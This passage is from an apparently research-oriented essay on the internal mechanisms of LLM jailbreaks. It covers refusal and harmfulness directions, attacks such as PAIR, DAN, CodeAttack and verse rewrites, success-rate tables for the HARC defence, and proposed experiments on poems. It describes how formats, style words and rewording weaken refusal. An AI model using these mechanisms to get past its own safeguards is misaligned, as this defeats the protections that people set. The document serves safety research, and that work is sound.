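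One possible reason is the choice of layer. Yona and colleagues, in their work on disguised words, reported that the refusal direction is most effective at layer 12 in a closely related Llama model. In Chua and colleagues' measurements, harmfulness and refusal nearly coincide at that depth and can be distinguished only in late layers, where the response may already be determined. A refusal signal at layer 27 may therefore have little influence on the response.

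None of these jailbreaks uses verse. PAIR is perhaps the closest to the converted poems, because a model rewords each request while keeping its aim, and DAN is closer to a story in which a character speaks. If those comparisons hold, poems would lower the harmfulness signal and stories wouldn't. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since PAIR keeps rewording a request until a version works and the poems were written in a single attempt.

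Chua and colleagues also extended both directions to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Replies to DAN and PAIR activated both signals strongly, and replies to CodeAttack moderately. The team concludes that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, but too late to change course. This is relevant to why a model finishes the recipe after it has written "flour". But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the harmfulness direction for replies is the difference between harmful and harmless replies, so almost any harmful reply should score high on it. The team also measured each jailbreak at the token where its signals peaked, which makes the signals' recovery look stronger than an average would.

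### Training the two signals to rise together

HARC stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, a training method that Chua and colleagues designed so that whatever activates one signal also activates the other. For a harmful prompt, let *p* be the cosine similarity between the model's activation and each direction, and let *m* be a target. The penalty is:

max(0, *m* − *p* for harmfulness) + max(0, *m* − *p* for refusal)

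Suppose the target is 0.5 and a harmful prompt scores 0.6 on harmfulness and 0.1 on refusal. The first score gets no penalty and the second gets a penalty of 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal and leaves the harmfulness signal alone. For harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive score. It applies similar penalties to the replies. It also trains the model on written refusals and keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to what they were.

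The table compares the original models with HARC and with ordinary refusal training on the same examples. The first four rows give the percentage of attacks that succeeded. PAP uses persuasive rewrites, and DeepInception wraps the request in nested imaginary scenes. The last row gives the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

| | Llama, original | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, HARC | Qwen, original | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, HARC |
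|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| PAP | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 27.5 | 4.0 |
| DeepInception | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 63.7 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| CodeAttack | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |
| Harmless questions refused | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 33.9 | 2.6 |

HARC made the models much safer overall, but ordinary refusal training did about as well against PAIR, so coupling was not needed for that improvement. HARC's clearest advantage is that it did not increase refusals of harmless questions on this test.

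CodeAttack resisted both methods. Chua and colleagues explain that coupling can only strengthen an existing signal, and CodeAttack leaves both signals near zero. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, however, HARC cut CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, so a bigger model may detect more of what is hidden in the code.

This suggests an indirect test for poems, in which a researcher could train a model with HARC on prose alone and then send it harmful poems. Coupling should restore most of the refusals if the poems leave the harmfulness signal high, but do little if they leave both signals near zero, as with CodeAttack. The result would only be suggestive, because HARC still worked against PAIR, which also lowered the harmfulness signal. The test would also need to be run on a copy of the model with ordinary refusal training for comparison.

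DeepInception is the attack in the table closest to fiction, and HARC stopped it almost completely. Chua and colleagues measured the two signals only for DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack, so we don't know how DeepInception's imaginary scenes affected either one.

### Whether jailbreaks share a mechanism

If all jailbreaks worked the same way inside a model, results from persona and code jailbreaks would also be evidence about poems. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found signs of a shared mechanism across 25 jailbreak types in four open models. Their extended version of the study (2026) covers 26 types and adds three models.

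For each jailbreak type, the researchers computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activations that the jailbreak caused. They then reran jailbreaks that had succeeded, subtracting one type's vector from the model's activations as it answered. In the four original models, the success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, even when the vector came mostly from a different type of jailbreak than the ones being tested. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the success rate at 57% to 71%.

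Ball and colleagues also found that effective jailbreaks lowered a harmfulness signal in most of the models. When they removed the harmfulness part from the vectors, subtracting them blocked fewer jailbreaks. In Vicuna 13B, for example, 48% of the jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with 2% when they subtracted the complete vectors. In MPT 7B, removing it made almost no difference. So a lower estimate of harm seems to be a large part, but not all, of what jailbreaks share, at least in most of these models.

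Two jailbreak types, "distractors" and "poems", lowered the harmfulness signal most. This supports the harm-salience explanation less directly than it appears to, because "poems" is probably a fixed template that asks for poetry in the answer, not a request written in verse. It was also one of the less effective types, succeeding 30% to 63% of the time, while a persona jailbreak that lowered the signal less succeeded 68% to 98% of the time. If jailbreaks worked only by lowering the model's estimate of harm, we would expect "poems" to succeed more often than the persona jailbreak.

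Ball and colleagues' harmfulness signal may also have included some refusal. In the 2024 version, they took the signal from the tag that ends the instruction, close to where Zhao and colleagues later found refusal. When Ball and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens of the request, the drop was smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and trained probes on five models to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were right over 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, as long as every method appeared in the training data. When tested on a method left out of training, the probes often did worse than guessing. Only the Mistral model's probes consistently did better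 than guessing.

Part of the probe's original accuracy may have come from recognising the method. Success rates varied greatly between methods, so a probe could be quite accurate just by learning which templates usually work. That would not help it with a method absent from its training data.

The two studies are compatible if different jailbreaks weaken refusal through different mechanisms. Ball and colleagues showed that one steering vector can counteract many jailbreaks, but a vector that generally increases refusal would do this whatever had weakened it. Kirch and colleagues' probes failed to transfer between some types of jailbreak, which suggests that the mechanisms differ. Poems might use yet another mechanism, so we can't assume that a probe that works on personas and code will work on verse.

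### Answer formats and style words

Even a change of format can lower the refusal signal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked models questions on hazardous topics from biology, chemistry and computer security, once as open questions and once as multiple-choice questions with an instruction to reply with a single letter. Models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they usually refused in open form.

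In Llama-3.1-8B, the open versions of frequently refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. The effect was much weaker and noisier in Qwen3-8B, which had only a few dozen refused questions to compare.

When Epifantsev and colleagues showed Llama the answer choices without asking for a letter, the probability that its reply would open like a refusal was about 0.5. It fell to about 0.05 when they added the instruction to reply with only a letter, so the drop came from the instruction rather than the choices. Some of the drop is mechanical, because a model that obeys the instruction can't begin with "I'm sorry". A letter also reveals less than an explanation, so the model may be right to treat the request as less harmful.

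To test the cause, the team switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter. The refusal probability rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, whereas switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The recovery is small, but it suggests that picking an answer competes with refusing. This fits the competing-objectives explanation and makes the interpretive tasks in the folktales and the five-genre benchmark look more important. But the team didn't measure the harmfulness signal separately, so the format might have lowered that too.

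Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring style. They made two versions of each of 96 prompts, one with a harmful word added and one with a neutral word of the same length, and used the average difference in activations between the versions as a direction. Shifting activations along this direction raised refusal in eight models, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it. They then added each of 71,583 words to harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse and measured how far each word moved the activations along this direction.

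Sexual terms and slurs moved the activations furthest towards refusal. Words for styles, such as "poetic", "whimsical" and "shakespearean", were at the other end of the range. Words of this kind had also lowered refusal of harmful prompts.

This ranking gives the licence explanation mixed support. Zhang and colleagues had guessed that words suggesting fiction, education or permission would also lower refusal, and none of those groups did so reliably. Of the three, the fiction words lowered it most, by about 3 points, but the margin of error included zero. If models were more permissive towards art, naming fiction should lower refusal at least as much as naming a poetic tone. However, one word at the end of a prompt does little to set up a story, and *DeflectBench* shows that a complete educational frame can remove nearly all refusals. The model answered in the style that the style words named,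 so those words may have worked by giving it something to do.

In the model that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, late-layer MLPs produced 73% of a harmful word's effect along this direction and direct attention to the word produced 1%, so a study of attention patterns would have missed nearly all of the effect.

### Probes that respond to the sound of harm

A harmfulness measurement is useful for poems only if it still tracks harm when the usual words are missing. Tsatsos tested this in October 2026. He trained his probes on XSTest because its safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, so vocabulary should be a poor way to tell them apart. On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used only the text.

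On prompts from other sources, that lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are labeled harmless. A few of those labels may be wrong, because they came from an automated moderation process. Still, Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to how harmful a prompt looks.

This kind of error would bias results towards the harm-salience explanation. Suppose a probe for forbidden baking gives half its weight to the meaning of a request and half to words like "flour". A prose request for a cake recipe scores 1. A poem about a soft tower scores 0.5 because it lacks those words, even if the model has identified the tower as a cake. A researcher who saw only the drop would wrongly conclude that the metaphor had hidden the harm from the model.

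*harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post on the Olmo models, warns that a direction can accurately separate the prompts it came from by using superficial features of their wording or structure. The post also found that different kinds of harm do not share one direction. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk. A direction built mostly from prompts about weapons and fraud could therefore miss the harm in a poem about someone's private data. Converting prompts to poems increased unsafe answers most in the privacy category.

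### The missing measurement on poems

Nobody appears to have published measurements of the refusal or harmfulness direction on matched poems and prose. Much of the material needed to make them already exists. Sorokoletova and colleagues have labelled Qwen3-14B's answers to the converted poems and to all but three of the prose originals. The model answered 563 poems and 125 prose requests unsafely. In at least 435 pairs, then, the prose got a safe answer and the poem an unsafe one, even if the poems matched to those 125 requests and to the three unlabelled originals all got unsafe answers.

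Measuring those pairs would show whether the signals fall, but not why, because the poems are longer and avoid the usual words. The experiment needs intermediate versions of each request:

| Version of the cake request | Form | Words like "cake" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | Prose | Kept | Short |
| Padded prose | Prose | Kept | Long |
| Disguised prose | Prose | Replaced | Long |
| Literal verse | Verse | Kept | Long |
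| Metaphorical verse | Verse | Replaced | Long |

Comparing plain prose with padded prose would isolate the effect of length. Comparing the four long versions with each other would then separate the effect of form from that of wording. All five versions should end with the same short sentence, because researchers read the harmfulness signal at the last token of the request, and a poem's closing word could otherwise affect the result.

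Each version also needs a harmless counterpart for comparison, such as a poem that asks for a bread recipe. Suppose padded prose scores 5 on harmfulness for cake and 2 for bread, while metaphorical verse scores 3.5 for cake and 0.5 for bread. Verse lowers both scores by 1.5, but the gap is still 3, so the model distinguishes the two requests as well as before. If the bread poem scored 3.2 instead, the gap would be only 0.3, and the model would barely distinguish them. The cake poem scores 3.5 in both cases, so its score alone can't show which of these has happened.

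The researchers should build their directions from prose and test them on verse, then do the reverse. If a direction found in prose can't control refusals of poems, a poem's low score on it means little. They should also compare each probe with a classifier given only the text, as Tsatsos did.

Researchers could then take poems that the model answered and raise the harmfulness signal to its level in the matching prose, but no higher, because a large enough push makes a model refuse even harmless requests. If this restores refusals and a random push of the same size doesn't, that would be good evidence for the harm-salience explanation. If the signal is already as high in the poems as in the prose, that explanation is wrong for this model.

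That would leave the coverage and licence explanations. The researchers might be able to tell them apart by adding a sentence to the baker's tale that calls the recipe either real or, as a control, fictional, and measuring the refusal and harmfulness signals for each version. If the licence explanation is right, calling the recipe real should raise the refusal signal more than calling it fictional, while the harmfulness signal stays about the same in both versions.
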